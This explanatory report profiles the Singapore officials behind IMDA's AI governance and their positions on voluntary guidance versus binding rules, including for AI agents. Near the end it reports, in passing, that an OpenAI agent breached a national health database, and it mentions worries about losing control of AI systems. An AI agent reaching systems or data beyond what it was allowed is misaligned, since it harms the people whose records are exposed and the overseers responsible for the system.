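# The officials who lead IMDA's AI governance work, and their public positions

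## Who leads IMDA's AI governance work, and who decides what?

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the Singapore government agency that regulates and promotes the country's digital and media sectors. IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the privacy regulator within IMDA, publish Singapore's main guidance on how organisations should use artificial intelligence. The guidance is voluntary. IMDA also developed AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their AI systems against governance principles.

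Five people are most prominent in this work. Josephine Teo is the minister responsible for it. Lew Chuen Hong ran IMDA from 2020 to 2025, and Ng Cher Pong has run it since. Denise Wong heads the part of IMDA that writes AI policy and has also headed the PDPC since April 2026. Yeong Zee Kin, a former deputy commissioner of the PDPC, is associated with the first AI framework, released in 2019. Several of them have held two or three posts at once, so readers can easily credit the wrong person with a decision or mistake a recommendation for an order.

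### From Parliament to the agency

Singapore's ministers are members of Parliament. The Prime Minister's Office explains in *The Cabinet* that the Cabinet is responsible for all government policies and answers for them collectively to Parliament. Teo sets the direction of AI policy, but the whole Cabinet therefore shares responsibility for it, and Parliament must pass any new law.

Josephine Teo has held her ministerial post since 15 May 2021, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*. Her title was originally Minister for Communications and Information, as listed in an older biography, Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour*. The ministry became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in 2024. Teo entered Parliament in 2006 and was Minister for Manpower from May 2018 until she took over the communications portfolio. She was also Second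 Minister for Home Affairs until May 2025, and she is in charge of cybersecurity and of Smart Nation, the government's digitalisation programme. She was still minister on 14 October 2026, when CNA journalist Nicolas Ng's *Governments alone cannot solve emerging cyber threats* (2026) reported her remarks on cooperation with the private sector.

Jasmin Lau, the Senior Minister of State at MDDI, also answers for the ministry in Parliament. She replied on 4 November 2026 when the member of Parliament Tin Pei Ling raised a motion on a national digital identity infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), Lau said Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools and taking actions with little human supervision.

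MDDI oversees IMDA and announces its chief executives. It did this in 2020, when it was called MCI, in *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority*, and again in 2025 in *New Chief Executive Appointments in the Infocomm Media Development Authority*. At the time of the 2025 announcement, Joseph Leong was the ministry's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, and Russell Tham chaired IMDA's board.

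Formally, then, the minister decides policy and the agency carries it out, but the division is probably less clear in practice. In the interview *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC* (Roy Choudhury, 2024), Wong described her daily work as overseeing data and AI governance policy, "working closely" with MDDI. Officials at her level draft the documents and explain them in public, so they can develop a position inside IMDA well before a minister speaks about it.

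### The chief executives

The first AI framework predates both chief executives named above. Tan Kiat How led IMDA from 1 January 2017 and was also PDPC commissioner. PDPC's *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020) credits him with guiding the framework's development. The framework was published during his tenure in 2019, as was its second edition in January 2020.

Lew took over both of Tan's posts on 20 June 2020. He had been Chief of Navy from 2017 to 2020 and had joined IMDA the month before as deputy chief executive for development. Earlier, he had directed the research and enterprise division at the Ministry of Trade and Industry. In a farewell notice, MDDI credits him with driving amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), the country's privacy law, to "enable better use of data for innovation", and with working with industry on AI governance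 through the AI Verify Foundation. Such notices rarely separate what a chief executive did from what the agency did under him, so this one is good evidence of his responsibilities but weaker evidence of his personal part in any one framework.

Ng came from outside the field. He had been chief executive of the National Library Board since December 2019, and before that founding chief executive of SkillsFuture Singapore, the national adult training agency. He joined IMDA as chief executive designate on 15 October 2025 and took full charge on 1 November. The agentic framework, IMDA's voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI agents, came out in January 2026, less than three months after he took charge. Much of the drafting may well have happened before he arrived.

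### The privacy commissioner and the policy group

IMDA's Data Innovation and Protection Group is responsible for AI policy. According to IMDA's *Data Innovation & Protection*, the group covers AI and data innovation, work with the wider industry, and the PDPC. The PDPC has two divisions, one for policy and technology and one for consumer services and investigation. The group therefore includes both the staff who write voluntary AI guidance and the staff who investigate breaches of the privacy law.

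Denise Wong leads IMDA's AI governance work as an assistant chief executive. A lawyer by background, she was a law clerk and assistant registrar at the Supreme Court, then a state counsel in the Attorney-General's Chambers. She joined IMDA on 1 September 2021, according to the OECD's profile, *Denise Wong*, and worked first on online harms. Her team took legislative amendments on social media through Parliament, and she then set up the office that regulates the platforms. She became deputy commissioner of the PDPC on 1 July 2023 and commissioner on 1 April 2026. She kept her IMDA post and continues to oversee AI governance policy from it, according to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

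In the five months before her promotion, from 1 November 2025 to 31 March 2026, the commissioner was almost certainly Ng. Lew was still deciding cases as commissioner on 31 October 2025, the date of PDPC's *Air Sino-Euro Associates Travel Pte. Ltd* (2025). IMDA's list of the group's managers, last updated that day, already names Ng as commissioner, presumably because the handover was due on 1 November. Lee (2026), in *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*, counts Wong as the fifth commissioner, which is consistent with Ng being the fourth if Lew was the third, Tan the second and one other person served before 2017.

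From 2017 until Wong's promotion in 2026, IMDA's chief executive was always also the privacy commissioner. The commissioner now ranks below the chief executive inside IMDA, but she oversees all of the PDPC's regulatory and enforcement decisions.

The dates for Yeong are less certain. His name does not appear in PDPC's 2020 and 2026 notices of a new commissioner or in IMDA's October 2025 list. Wong became deputy commissioner on 1 July 2023, which suggests that Yeong had left that post by then but does not show exactly when. Yeong's present job is unconfirmed.

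Several officials just below this level speak often for Singapore on AI. Lee Wan Sie is IMDA's cluster director for AI governance and safety (Singapore Conference on AI, *Wan Sie LEE*, 2025). Her duties include developing AI regulatory policies and working with other governments (Singapore FinTech Festival, *Lee Wan Sie*). Ong Chen Hui is the assistant chief executive for business and technology, a separate group from Wong's. She developed the AI Verify toolkit, according to her 2025 speaker biography for Singapore International Cyber Week. In October 2025, Adeline Tung directed the PDPC's policy and technology division, and Bay Chun How directed its investigations side.

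Wong's appointment is the latest known change in the senior posts as of early December 2026.

| Office | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Minister responsible for IMDA | Josephine Teo | 15 May 2021 to present |
| Chief executive, IMDA | Tan Kiat How | 1 January 2017 to June 2020 |
| | Lew Chuen Hong | 20 June 2020 to 31 October 2025 |
| | Ng Cher Pong | 1 November 2025 to present |
| Commissioner, PDPC | Tan Kiat How | January 2017 to June 2020 |
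| | Lew Chuen Hong | 20 June 2020 to 31 October 2025 |
| | Ng Cher Pong | November 2025 to March 2026 (inferred) |
| | Denise Wong | 1 April 2026 to present |
| Chair, AI Verify Foundation | Ong Chen Hui | in post in 2025 |
| Executive director, AI Verify Foundation | Shameek Kundu | in post in April 2025 |

### The AI Verify Foundation and the Singapore AI Safety Institute

Teo announced the launch of the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 (PR Newswire, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, 2023). The foundation aims to have companies and outside programmers help build open-source tools for testing AI. AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes it as a not-for-profit that IMDA wholly owns.

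Companies can join the AI Verify Foundation, but two documents describe their influence differently. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* names seven premier members (Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and IMDA itself) and says they set the strategic direction and development roadmap of AI Verify. Under the Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative, with one vote, to a governing committee. The committee gives only "guidance" on strategy, though it sets the direction of the product roadmap. A footnote adds that the member companies are not members of the Foundation under its constitution and have none of the rights that company law gives to such members. The charter is the better guide to who holds control. The companies have real influence over the tools, but IMDA owns the body that makes them.

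Shameek Kundu runs the Foundation day to day. He was its executive director in April 2025, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Shameek KUNDU* (2025), and an undated OECD profile, *Shameek Kundu*, gives him the same title. He was earlier group chief data officer at Standard Chartered Bank and then worked at TruEra, an American start-up that sold AI testing software. Part of his job is to build up a market of firms that provide assurance, meaning tests and other evidence that an AI system behaves as intended. Ong chairs the Foundation. It is unclear whether that makes her chair of the governing committee, which the premier members' representatives elect.

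Wong has no documented post at the Foundation. Her OECD profile, the PDPC's notice of her appointment and her conference biography describe her offices in detail, but none mentions one there. Her connection to the Foundation is through policy, since her group oversees the AI governance work that the Foundation's tools support. Lee Wan Sie has a closer connection, because the FinTech Festival lists her under both the Foundation and IMDA.

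Wong does have a formal role in the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the national body that tests and evaluates AI models for safety risks. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Denise Wong*, written while she was still deputy commissioner, names her as its co-director, with oversight of its policy, engineering and research. The institute works closely with the Digital Trust Centre, which researches technologies that support trust in digital systems. A speaker list from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU) names Lam Kwok Yan, a professor there, as executive director of both the centre and the institute.

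### What they can order and what they can only recommend

Of the instruments here, only the PDPA lets these officials compel a company to do something. The PDPC can investigate an organisation under the Act, decide whether it broke the law and issue directions. In the Air Sino-Euro case, which is typical, the PDPC investigated a travel company after someone gained unauthorised access to personal data. The issues were weak security arrangements and the lack of a data protection officer and internal policies. Such cases come at a steady but modest rate. WongPartnership's *Data Protection Quarterly Updates* counted three published decisions between July and September 2025.

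This power covers AI only when personal data is involved. Wong can act if a company's AI system mishandles customers' records, but the PDPA gives her no power to act if an AI agent wrecks a supplier's stock system without touching anyone's personal data, even if the company tested the agent badly.

The AI frameworks are much broader in scope and carry no penalties. IMDA "encourages" organisations to use them. The main publications and tools are the 2019 framework (23 January), its second edition (21 January 2020), AI Verify (released for an international pilot in May 2022), a draft framework for generative AI (open for comment until 15 March 2024), the agentic framework (January 2026) and a starter kit for testing AI agents. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reported on the starter kit on 14 October 2026.

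In May 2026 Teo announced a programme under which the AI Verify Foundation will accredit firms that test AI systems, with a launch due by the third quarter of the year. Hiring an outside tester is also voluntary under this programme. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes it as helping companies that want to hire one.

The PDPC's advisory guidelines sit between the statute and the frameworks, and they cause the most confusion. In July 2026 the PDPC put forward guidelines on the use of personal data to train AI. Lee called the notification they require "mandatory" in a headline in *The Business Times*. Nine days later Chng (2026) wrote that organisations "must" notify consumers, but under the headline *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules*. Both "mandatory" and "avoids prescribed rules" are defensible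 descriptions. The PDPC's guidelines are not legally binding, as PwC Legal's *Data Protection Laws* points out, but they show how the regulator interprets the PDPA, which is binding and already requires organisations to tell people why they are collecting their data. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the guidelines, but it risks the PDPC finding that it has breached the PDPA, in a decision that Wong would oversee.

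## How did Yeong Zee Kin explain the first framework's voluntary approach?

Yeong Zee Kin favoured voluntary guidance mainly because he thought it was too early for binding rules. He argued that companies had too little experience with AI for anyone to know what good practice looked like, and that early rules would discourage them from using it. He also thought that existing laws already covered many of the possible harms. As deputy commissioner of the PDPC at the time, he oversaw the enforcement of one of those laws, the PDPA.

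### From a privacy paper to an AI framework

In its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data*, published on 5 June 2018, the PDPC reasoned that companies in a services economy like Singapore's would probably use AI in systems that process personal data, so a framework for AI would also serve data protection. The commission wanted governance to be "light-touch" and technology-neutral, so that premature rules would not distort AI's development. It hoped that companies and trade associations would adapt the paper into their own voluntary codes.

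In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), IMDA presented the paper as one of three linked initiatives, along with an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data and a university research programme. IMDA said it aimed to support Singapore as a hub for AI development, so the guidance was industrial policy as well as consumer protection from the start.

Tan Kiat How, then the privacy commissioner, defended this combination seven weeks later in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC* (Tan, 2018). He told a privacy conference that stringent data protection laws might stifle innovation. But he thought a regulator's silence could also do harm, because consumers are slow to adopt technology they do not trust. He believed there was a "viable middle ground", and said the PDPC would work with the Advisory Council to turn the discussion paper into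 a model framework.

The first edition, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), is adapted from that paper. S Iswaran, then communications minister, announced it on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) called it a "living document". The PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) invited organisations to try the recommended measures and send comments by 30 June.

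The PDPC released the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) at Davos a year later. The commission added examples from real companies and new measures such as robustness and auditability. It also clarified that a company needs to audit an algorithm only when a regulator asks it to as part of a forensic investigation.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Yeong Zee Kin*, an undated biography, says that Yeong "spearheaded" the framework. DealStreetAsia's *Yeong Zee Kin* uses the same word and adds that he oversaw the review and amendment of the PDPA between 2018 and 2020. Such biographies often draw on text from the person they describe. They are compatible with the credit the PDPC gives Tan, since Tan ran the organisation and Yeong worked directly on data and AI policy, but neither the biographies nor that credit shows who wrote any particular passage.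 Yeong's interviews are a better source for his reasoning.

### How the framework works

The PDPC built the framework on two principles. Organisations that use AI to make decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", putting people's well-being and safety first. The commission conceded that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible. The guidance is for organisations that deploy AI at scale, and excludes those that only update off-the-shelf software that now includes AI.

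The recommendations cover four areas of practice:

- **Internal governance:** who in the organisation is responsible for AI. Mastercard, one of the examples, has a council that reviews high-risk uses, while low-risk projects go ahead without its review.
- **Human involvement:** how far a person should control or supervise the system's decisions.
- **Operations management:** how to choose data and to build, test and maintain models. The recruitment software firm pymetrics uses a test from US employment law. If its model selects 50 out of 100 men, it must also select at least 40 out of 100 women.
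- **Communication:** what to tell customers and other people about the use of AI.

The framework is most specific about human involvement, for which it gives three options. With a human "in the loop", the system only makes recommendations and a person makes each decision, as when a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses. With a human "over the loop", a person supervises the system and can take control. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts without any human override.

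To choose between these options, a company estimates how likely a decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. Rating each as high or low produces a matrix with four cells. The PDPC left companies to define harm and calculate the ratings, since a hospital's wrong diagnosis and a clothing store's bad recommendation have very different consequences. It also advised them to consider factors such as whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could realistically intervene. Nobody can approve every transaction in high-speed financial trading, for example.

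The PDPC gives the example of an online store that wants AI to recommend food products based on customers' browsing and past purchases. The store first defines the harm as a recommendation that does not meet the customer's perceived needs. It then rates the severity as low because customers still decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability of harm depends on how well the system works, but because the severity is low, the store can leave humans out of the loop either way, provided that it reviews this choice regularly.

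The result depends on which risks the store counts in the first step. If it also counted the risk of recommending a product with nuts to a customer with a nut allergy, severity would no longer be low. The PDPC warned that this was a simple illustration, and said companies could test the method on harder cases.

The second edition includes a real case with the same difficulty. Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company, uses AI to make more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for people to check. It judged that a poor allocation usually causes little or no harm to life, so it left humans out of the loop and continued to review the model's performance. But allocations also affect what drivers earn. The model takes drivers' preferences into account, yet the published summary of Grab's reasoning about harm does not mention their income.

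The PDPC's 2018 discussion paper covered the opposite corner of the matrix, where a company rates both probability and severity as high. The company may decide to keep a human in the loop, and should then also make its decisions repeatable and traceable. The PDPC added that the company might see no need to tell customers much about its internal processes, because a person makes the final decision. This is odd advice, since the people who face the most serious decisions could end up with the least information about them.

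### Why guidance came before law

Yeong gave his fullest explanation to Angela Daly and Aishwarya Natarajan in the KAS-Strathclyde Interview Series on AI, Global Governance and Ethics, apparently in 2020. He said industry had not worked with AI long enough for best practices to develop, so governance had to be "voluntary and light-touch for now". He also said regulation would increase compliance costs and discourage companies from trying new uses. That is plausible for a small firm considering its first AI project, but Yeong gave no estimate of the costs and no example of a project that regulation had stopped.

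He also wanted to know how far existing laws would apply. When one company builds an AI system and another uses it, it can be hard to decide who should pay for any damage. Yeong thought that product liability law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, might settle some of these cases. He preferred to study that question before considering new legislation, and a research centre at Singapore Management University's law school was working on it. He did not rule out new laws, and cited the amendment to the Road Traffic Act that allowed public testing of autonomous vehicles as an example of one that had been needed.

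The framework applies to every sector and every kind of AI, while Yeong said that regulation should ideally be specific to each sector. These positions are consistent if the general guidance is a minimum and binding rules are reserved for particular uses. Yeong gave the example of a model that recognises objects. An online shop might use it to search for merchandise, which carries little risk, while an autonomous vehicle might need the same model to recognise road signs and people. He expected regulators to set standards for the vehicle's whole system of detection and response, including its brakes, and not just for the AI model. In his 2019 slides for the ASEAN Law Association, regulators similarly agree on common principles and then regulate individual sectors "where necessary".

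Another reason he gave for neutrality between technologies was that the outcomes society wants stay the same, so the law should treat new technology consistently with old. He accepted that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can learn and make decisions autonomously. His response was again a voluntary approach, in which he encouraged organisations to assess the risks of each use for themselves.

Yeong belonged to the expert group that developed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and was an observer at the European Commission's expert group. He told Daly and Natarajan that countries were likely to converge on principles but would keep applying them differently. For instance, societies differ in how much explanation they expect from a company. Singapore would contribute by turning the principles into practices that a company could "objectively and verifiably demonstrate". To help with this, IMDA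 and the PDPC produced a self-assessment guide with the World Economic Forum.

That emphasis on demonstrating good practice came from data protection. In GovInsider's *Inside Singapore's vision for data and privacy*, an undated article that seems to be from early 2020, Yeong said that a "box-checking compliance-only approach" to personal data was increasingly impractical. One problem was consent, because companies that train AI on large datasets cannot always predict how they will use the data later, and a sensor in a public place often has no screen on which to ask permission. He wanted companies to take more responsibility by assessing and reducing the risks before they share data in a new way. The framework applies much the same method to AI. Companies assess risks, choose safeguards and document their reasons so they can explain them to customers or regulators.

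But accountability for personal data is required by law. Fines under the PDPA can now reach 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore, as Truby (2026) notes in a review of *Law and Technology in Singapore*. Yeong supported stronger duties for companies, telling GovInsider that Singapore would make them report data breaches to the PDPC and to affected customers. He was evidently willing to use binding rules where he thought regulators understood the problem well enough to write them.

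### Firms that ignore the guidance

The main objection to the voluntary approach came during the PDPC's 2019 consultation from the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, which included AI researchers, data scientists and academics. In its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), the group wrote that following the framework takes time and money. A company is less likely to bother if it sees its rivals ignoring the framework and rushing to market. If the group is right, the voluntary approach puts careful firms at a disadvantage, because they pay for safeguards that careless ones skip.

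The group suggested that the PDPC hold meetings where companies could show each other that they intended to follow the framework. It also wanted the PDPC to define its principles precisely enough to check compliance, for instance by collecting samples of companies' data and decisions. It noted that the framework's acknowledgements listed only corporations and trade organisations, and urged the PDPC to consult academics and civil society as well.

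Yeong came closest to answering this in the KAS interview, where he said that careless firms still had to obey existing laws such as the PDPA. The PDPC similarly warned in the second edition that adopting the framework would not excuse a company from its legal duties. Yeong also said that Singapore was exploring a certificate for organisations with robust AI governance.

A certificate could help with the competition problem if customers preferred certified companies. It would do less for people who cannot choose which AI system is used on them, such as job applicants screened with AI. They would have to rely on existing law, which often helps only after the harm has happened, and only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to the AI system. So Yeong had an answer for harms that existing law covered, but not for careless conduct outside it.

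### Yeong's views since leaving the PDPC

Yeong left to become chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, which promotes and develops the legal profession, and started in April 2023. His first interviews there were more about legal practice than regulation. He told ALB, a legal magazine, that lawyers should experiment with large language models to learn their limits, and should keep confidential client information out of their prompts.

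He returned to regulation in *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*, an article for The Straits Times on 26 August 2024. He described a preference for using existing laws against AI-related harms and updating them if necessary. Singapore's misinformation laws, for example, already covered both deepfakes and manually altered images. He wrote that the country had decided against sweeping regulation "for now" but was ready to introduce new laws if needed.

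This is close to his position in 2020, but he no longer stressed industry's inexperience. He relied more on the reach of existing law and the need to develop objective ways of measuring whether AI systems meet a standard, and he named IMDA's AI Verify as part of that effort. Several of the new laws he listed made AI easier to develop. A change to copyright law let developers train models on copyrighted material they had lawful access to, and amendments to the PDPA let companies reuse personal data for research and business improvement.

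Two points in the article are hard to reconcile with his confidence in existing law. He wrote that Singapore's approach assumes that AI is "merely a tool", although in 2020 he had stressed its ability to make decisions autonomously. The assumption is even harder to defend for AI agents. He also called the opacity of algorithms that assign jobs to gig workers or set prices for consumers a "brewing problem", but did not identify a law that deals with it. Grab's trip allocation system, which he did not mention, is one such algorithm, and the PDPC had used it as an example of when to leave humans out of the loop.

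Yeong's more recent writing is about narrower legal questions. In *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, an undated guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, he discussed the debate over whether these models store copies of their training data, including personal data. The Singapore Academy of Law, where Yeong is chief executive, proposed changes to the copyright exception for AI training in *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026), but its recommendations are not good evidence of his own opinions.

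He also wrote two chapters on technology regulation for the 2025 edition of *Law and Technology in Singapore*. According to Truby, one explains how regulators can support innovation while limiting its risks, for example by letting companies try new services in a controlled setting. The other traces the worldwide move from broad legal immunity for online platforms towards binding duties to protect users. The chapters Truby describes are about telecommunications and online platforms, so they don't show whether Yeong has changed his mind about AI legislation since 2024.

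## When does Josephine Teo think AI needs binding rules?

Josephine Teo favours a binding rule when AI causes a clear harm, existing law does not address it, and the government has a remedy it expects to work. In other cases she has so far preferred voluntary guidance and testing. She expects AI to eventually need a safety system like civil aviation's, but she has not said when, or what would persuade her to make the guidance on AI agents compulsory.

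### From trust to law

Teo argues that AI needs safeguards if people are to adopt it. On 15 July 2024, when she argued for new safety guidelines, she said businesses and consumers might find AI products hard to trust if nobody reduced the risks. Support could then turn into a pushback that ends in "a standstill" (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore announces efforts to further strengthen AI governance*, 2024). On 7 July 2026, she told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that people "will not use a technology they do not trust" (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, 2026).

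Taken literally, this claim is doubtful. Teo told Parliament on 2 March 2026 that about 7 in 10 workers already used AI in some way. Most safeguards were voluntary or unfinished at the time. Her claim is more convincing for uses where mistakes could do serious harm. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), delivered on 18 May, she said she wanted businesses, public agencies and citizens to build AI "deeply into important systems". A hospital needs better evidence before it relies on AI for diagnosis than an office worker needs to try a chatbot out of curiosity.

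Teo also argues that safeguards should develop alongside AI use. She told a UN panel on 20 February 2026 that moving quickly and moving carefully would almost always be in tension, and that both were necessary (*Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*, 2026). She wants policymakers to balance them using scientific evidence as it arrives.

Teo gave her clearest account of when AI needs law on the same day, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). She said policymakers have to turn what they learn about safety into "operable guardrails", and that very often this would mean "regulations and laws". But she said badly targeted requirements could slow innovation and give citizens a "false promise" of protection. She wondered, for example, whether watermarking was the right way to deal with AI-generated content. If people can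 easily remove the watermarks, a law requiring them might reassure the public without protecting anyone.

In the same discussion, Teo gave a good argument for binding rules. Her example was a family that buys a couch from IKEA and relies on the company to have tested it, perhaps by simulating 25,000 jumps. She said it was unreasonable to expect people who use AI to impose safety conditions themselves, because they have no power over what companies sell them. Governments therefore had to work out where to make requirements mandatory. In other areas, she thought industry cooperation or insurance schemes might work better, and she saw "no easy landing point just yet". Her couch example is hard to reconcile with a mostly voluntary system, because voluntary testing protects users only if the seller chooses to do it.

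### The laws so far

Singapore's recent laws on AI-related content deal with narrow harms. In 2024, Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, which MDDI (2026) described as preventing the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content about candidates during elections. This harm is very clear, with a small group of victims and a limited period. The act restricts content and does not set standards for building or testing AI systems.

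In February 2026, Teo described a second law, which the government had introduced the year before to deal with harmful images, including AI-generated images of women and children. Online services had argued that they did not generate such content. Teo accepted this, so the law requires them to remove the content once someone notifies them of it. She did not name the law, but it was probably the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which MDDI was still calling "upcoming" in early 2026.

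For other harms, the ministry relies on general legislation. The police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams, and employers who use AI in hiring must follow the Workplace Fairness Act. On 7 July 2026, MDDI gave both as examples of how existing legislation already addressed many AI risks, although it also called the Workplace Fairness Act "upcoming", meaning workers did not yet have its protection.

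That reply also contains the government's most explicit test for new rules. Alex Yeo, a ruling-party member of Parliament (MP), had asked what thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use of AI. The ministry said it depended on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It said the government will act if those measures are inadequate and it can design a suitable response. These considerations are sensible, but they include no thresholds, so a company could not use them to predict whether its system would face regulation. Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs, but the ministry did not say yes or no.

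### Teo's case in 2026

Teo made her firmest promise of the spring in the March budget debate, when she said the government would "progressively strengthen safeguards" for "high-risk, high-impact systems like frontier models", meaning the most advanced AI models (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). She did not say whether these safeguards would be binding. She agreed with MPs Jessica Tan and Choo Pei Ling that governance should be practical and based on risk, and presented the new framework for agentic AI as the first of its kind from any government.

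By 18 May, when she opened the International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety, she was presenting safety as a way for Singapore to compete. She said the country could not outspend the biggest investors in AI but could offer them a trusted place to work. She listed four worries: the loss of trust in online content, cyberattacks, the effect on jobs, and dependence on a few companies and countries. She also mentioned experts' concern that people might lose control of AI systems. She said Singapore did not reject technologies for carrying risks, but also did not assume that markets alone would solve every problem.

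In that speech, Teo asked AI companies for responsibility, transparency and partnership, and asked researchers to make AI more reliable and controllable. These were appeals, with no penalty for companies that ignored them. She also gave a reason for caution about legislating too early. She said that governments without enough technical expertise of their own might regulate too slowly or in ways that don't work.

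Two days later, in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, she called governance approaches "far from settled" and said international rules would take time to form. Until then, she said, Singapore would set expectations and adjust them based on what happened in practice. IMDA was already updating the four-month-old agentic framework with case studies from companies such as PwC and Workday. Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, but careless companies can ignore it.

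Teo's July interview was mainly about adoption. "Speed is not such a good thing if we're headed in the wrong direction," she told Siew (2026) in *Moving fast with AI*. She acknowledged that a person might feel a technology's downsides sooner and more intensely than its benefits, and promised to address problems "as robustly as we can". She did not discuss legislation, and Siew did not ask about it.

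### What she said about aviation

Teo had already compared AI with aviation in February to explain why a small country should care about AI safety. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she said, but it cannot run an air hub without worrying about how companies build and maintain aircraft and how controllers manage air traffic.

On 17 September 2026 she took the comparison further in a LinkedIn post. She wrote that hundreds if not thousands of standards and regulations keep air passengers safe, and that civil aviation would never have grown without such assurances. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she added. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) presented this in its headline as a proposal for regulation, while CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) used the broader word "safeguards".

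CNA's word is closer to what she wrote. She argued that AI will need a comparable system one day and that the practical work should begin now. For Singapore, that work means developing ways to test AI, improving its ability to evaluate advanced models, and giving organisations practical guidance. She cited AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the model frameworks as examples (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She did not announce a bill, a date, a licensing authority or a list of systems that would need approval.

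Teo's post came five days after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to advance their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and xAI had supported him. Teo agreed that safeguards needed more research and testing, and that "this takes time", but she spoke of building them alongside adoption and did not call for a slowdown.

Civil aviation depends on compulsory checks before, during and after flights. Singapore has a partial equivalent of some of these for AI, but very little of it is compulsory:

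| Civil aviation | Nearest equivalent for AI in Singapore | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities certify aircraft as safe to fly | Testing with AI Verify or by an outside firm | No |
| Pilots, maintenance engineers and airlines need licences | No general licence to develop or deploy AI; a planned accreditation scheme for testers | No |
| Operators report accidents and official investigators look for the causes | Incident reporting under other laws, such as the PDPA; no general investigator for AI accidents | Only where another law applies |

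Rules can be stricter in particular sectors, as with the Road Traffic Act's rules for trials of autonomous vehicles. But most of the aviation system Teo described is still missing, mainly the compulsory parts. A company deploying an AI agent can skip testing because a competitor has done so, while an airline must be certified whatever its competitors do.

The comparison has limits because an aviation authority can ground an unsafe aircraft, but nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded. Teo recognised this problem in posts on 2 October, as Chee (2026) reported in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*. She called AI companies' own safeguards important but insufficient, because malicious users could turn to openly available models and run them independently. She concluded that Singapore had "no better alternative" than to strengthen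 its cyberdefences.

That is a good reason not to expect certification to stop criminals, but a weaker reason not to require it of a bank or hospital, which a regulator can easily find. The comparison also undercuts the idea that Singapore is too small to set binding conditions, since it can decide which passenger jets may land there even though it doesn't build them.

### AI agents in Parliament

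MPs have pressed the government hardest on AI agents. Andre Low, an opposition MP, asked in October 2025 how the government planned to regulate them, including through legislation. MDDI (2025) replied on 14 October that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges", that existing guidelines and regulations applied, and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them.

Another opposition MP, Sylvia Lim, asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary agentic framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) answered on 6 May that suitable safeguards were still evolving and that it would monitor how each sector used agents, but it named no trigger. In August, Cai Yinzhou, from the ruling party, asked whether requirements would become mandatory for high-consequence uses, and MDDI (2026) referred him to the January framework for guidance.

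The issue became more urgent in September, when Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health database in June. In a written answer on 6 October, Teo said no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack involving an unsupervised AI agent. She called for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach". CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that Singapore was studying stronger protections.

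Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State at MDDI and a former IMDA chief executive, took further questions the next day. He again called the risks "extensions of existing challenges" and said the ministry was reviewing its frameworks, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). The ministry had used almost the same wording a year earlier. IMDA had published the agentic framework in between, but the review had still not produced a binding rule for agents in general.

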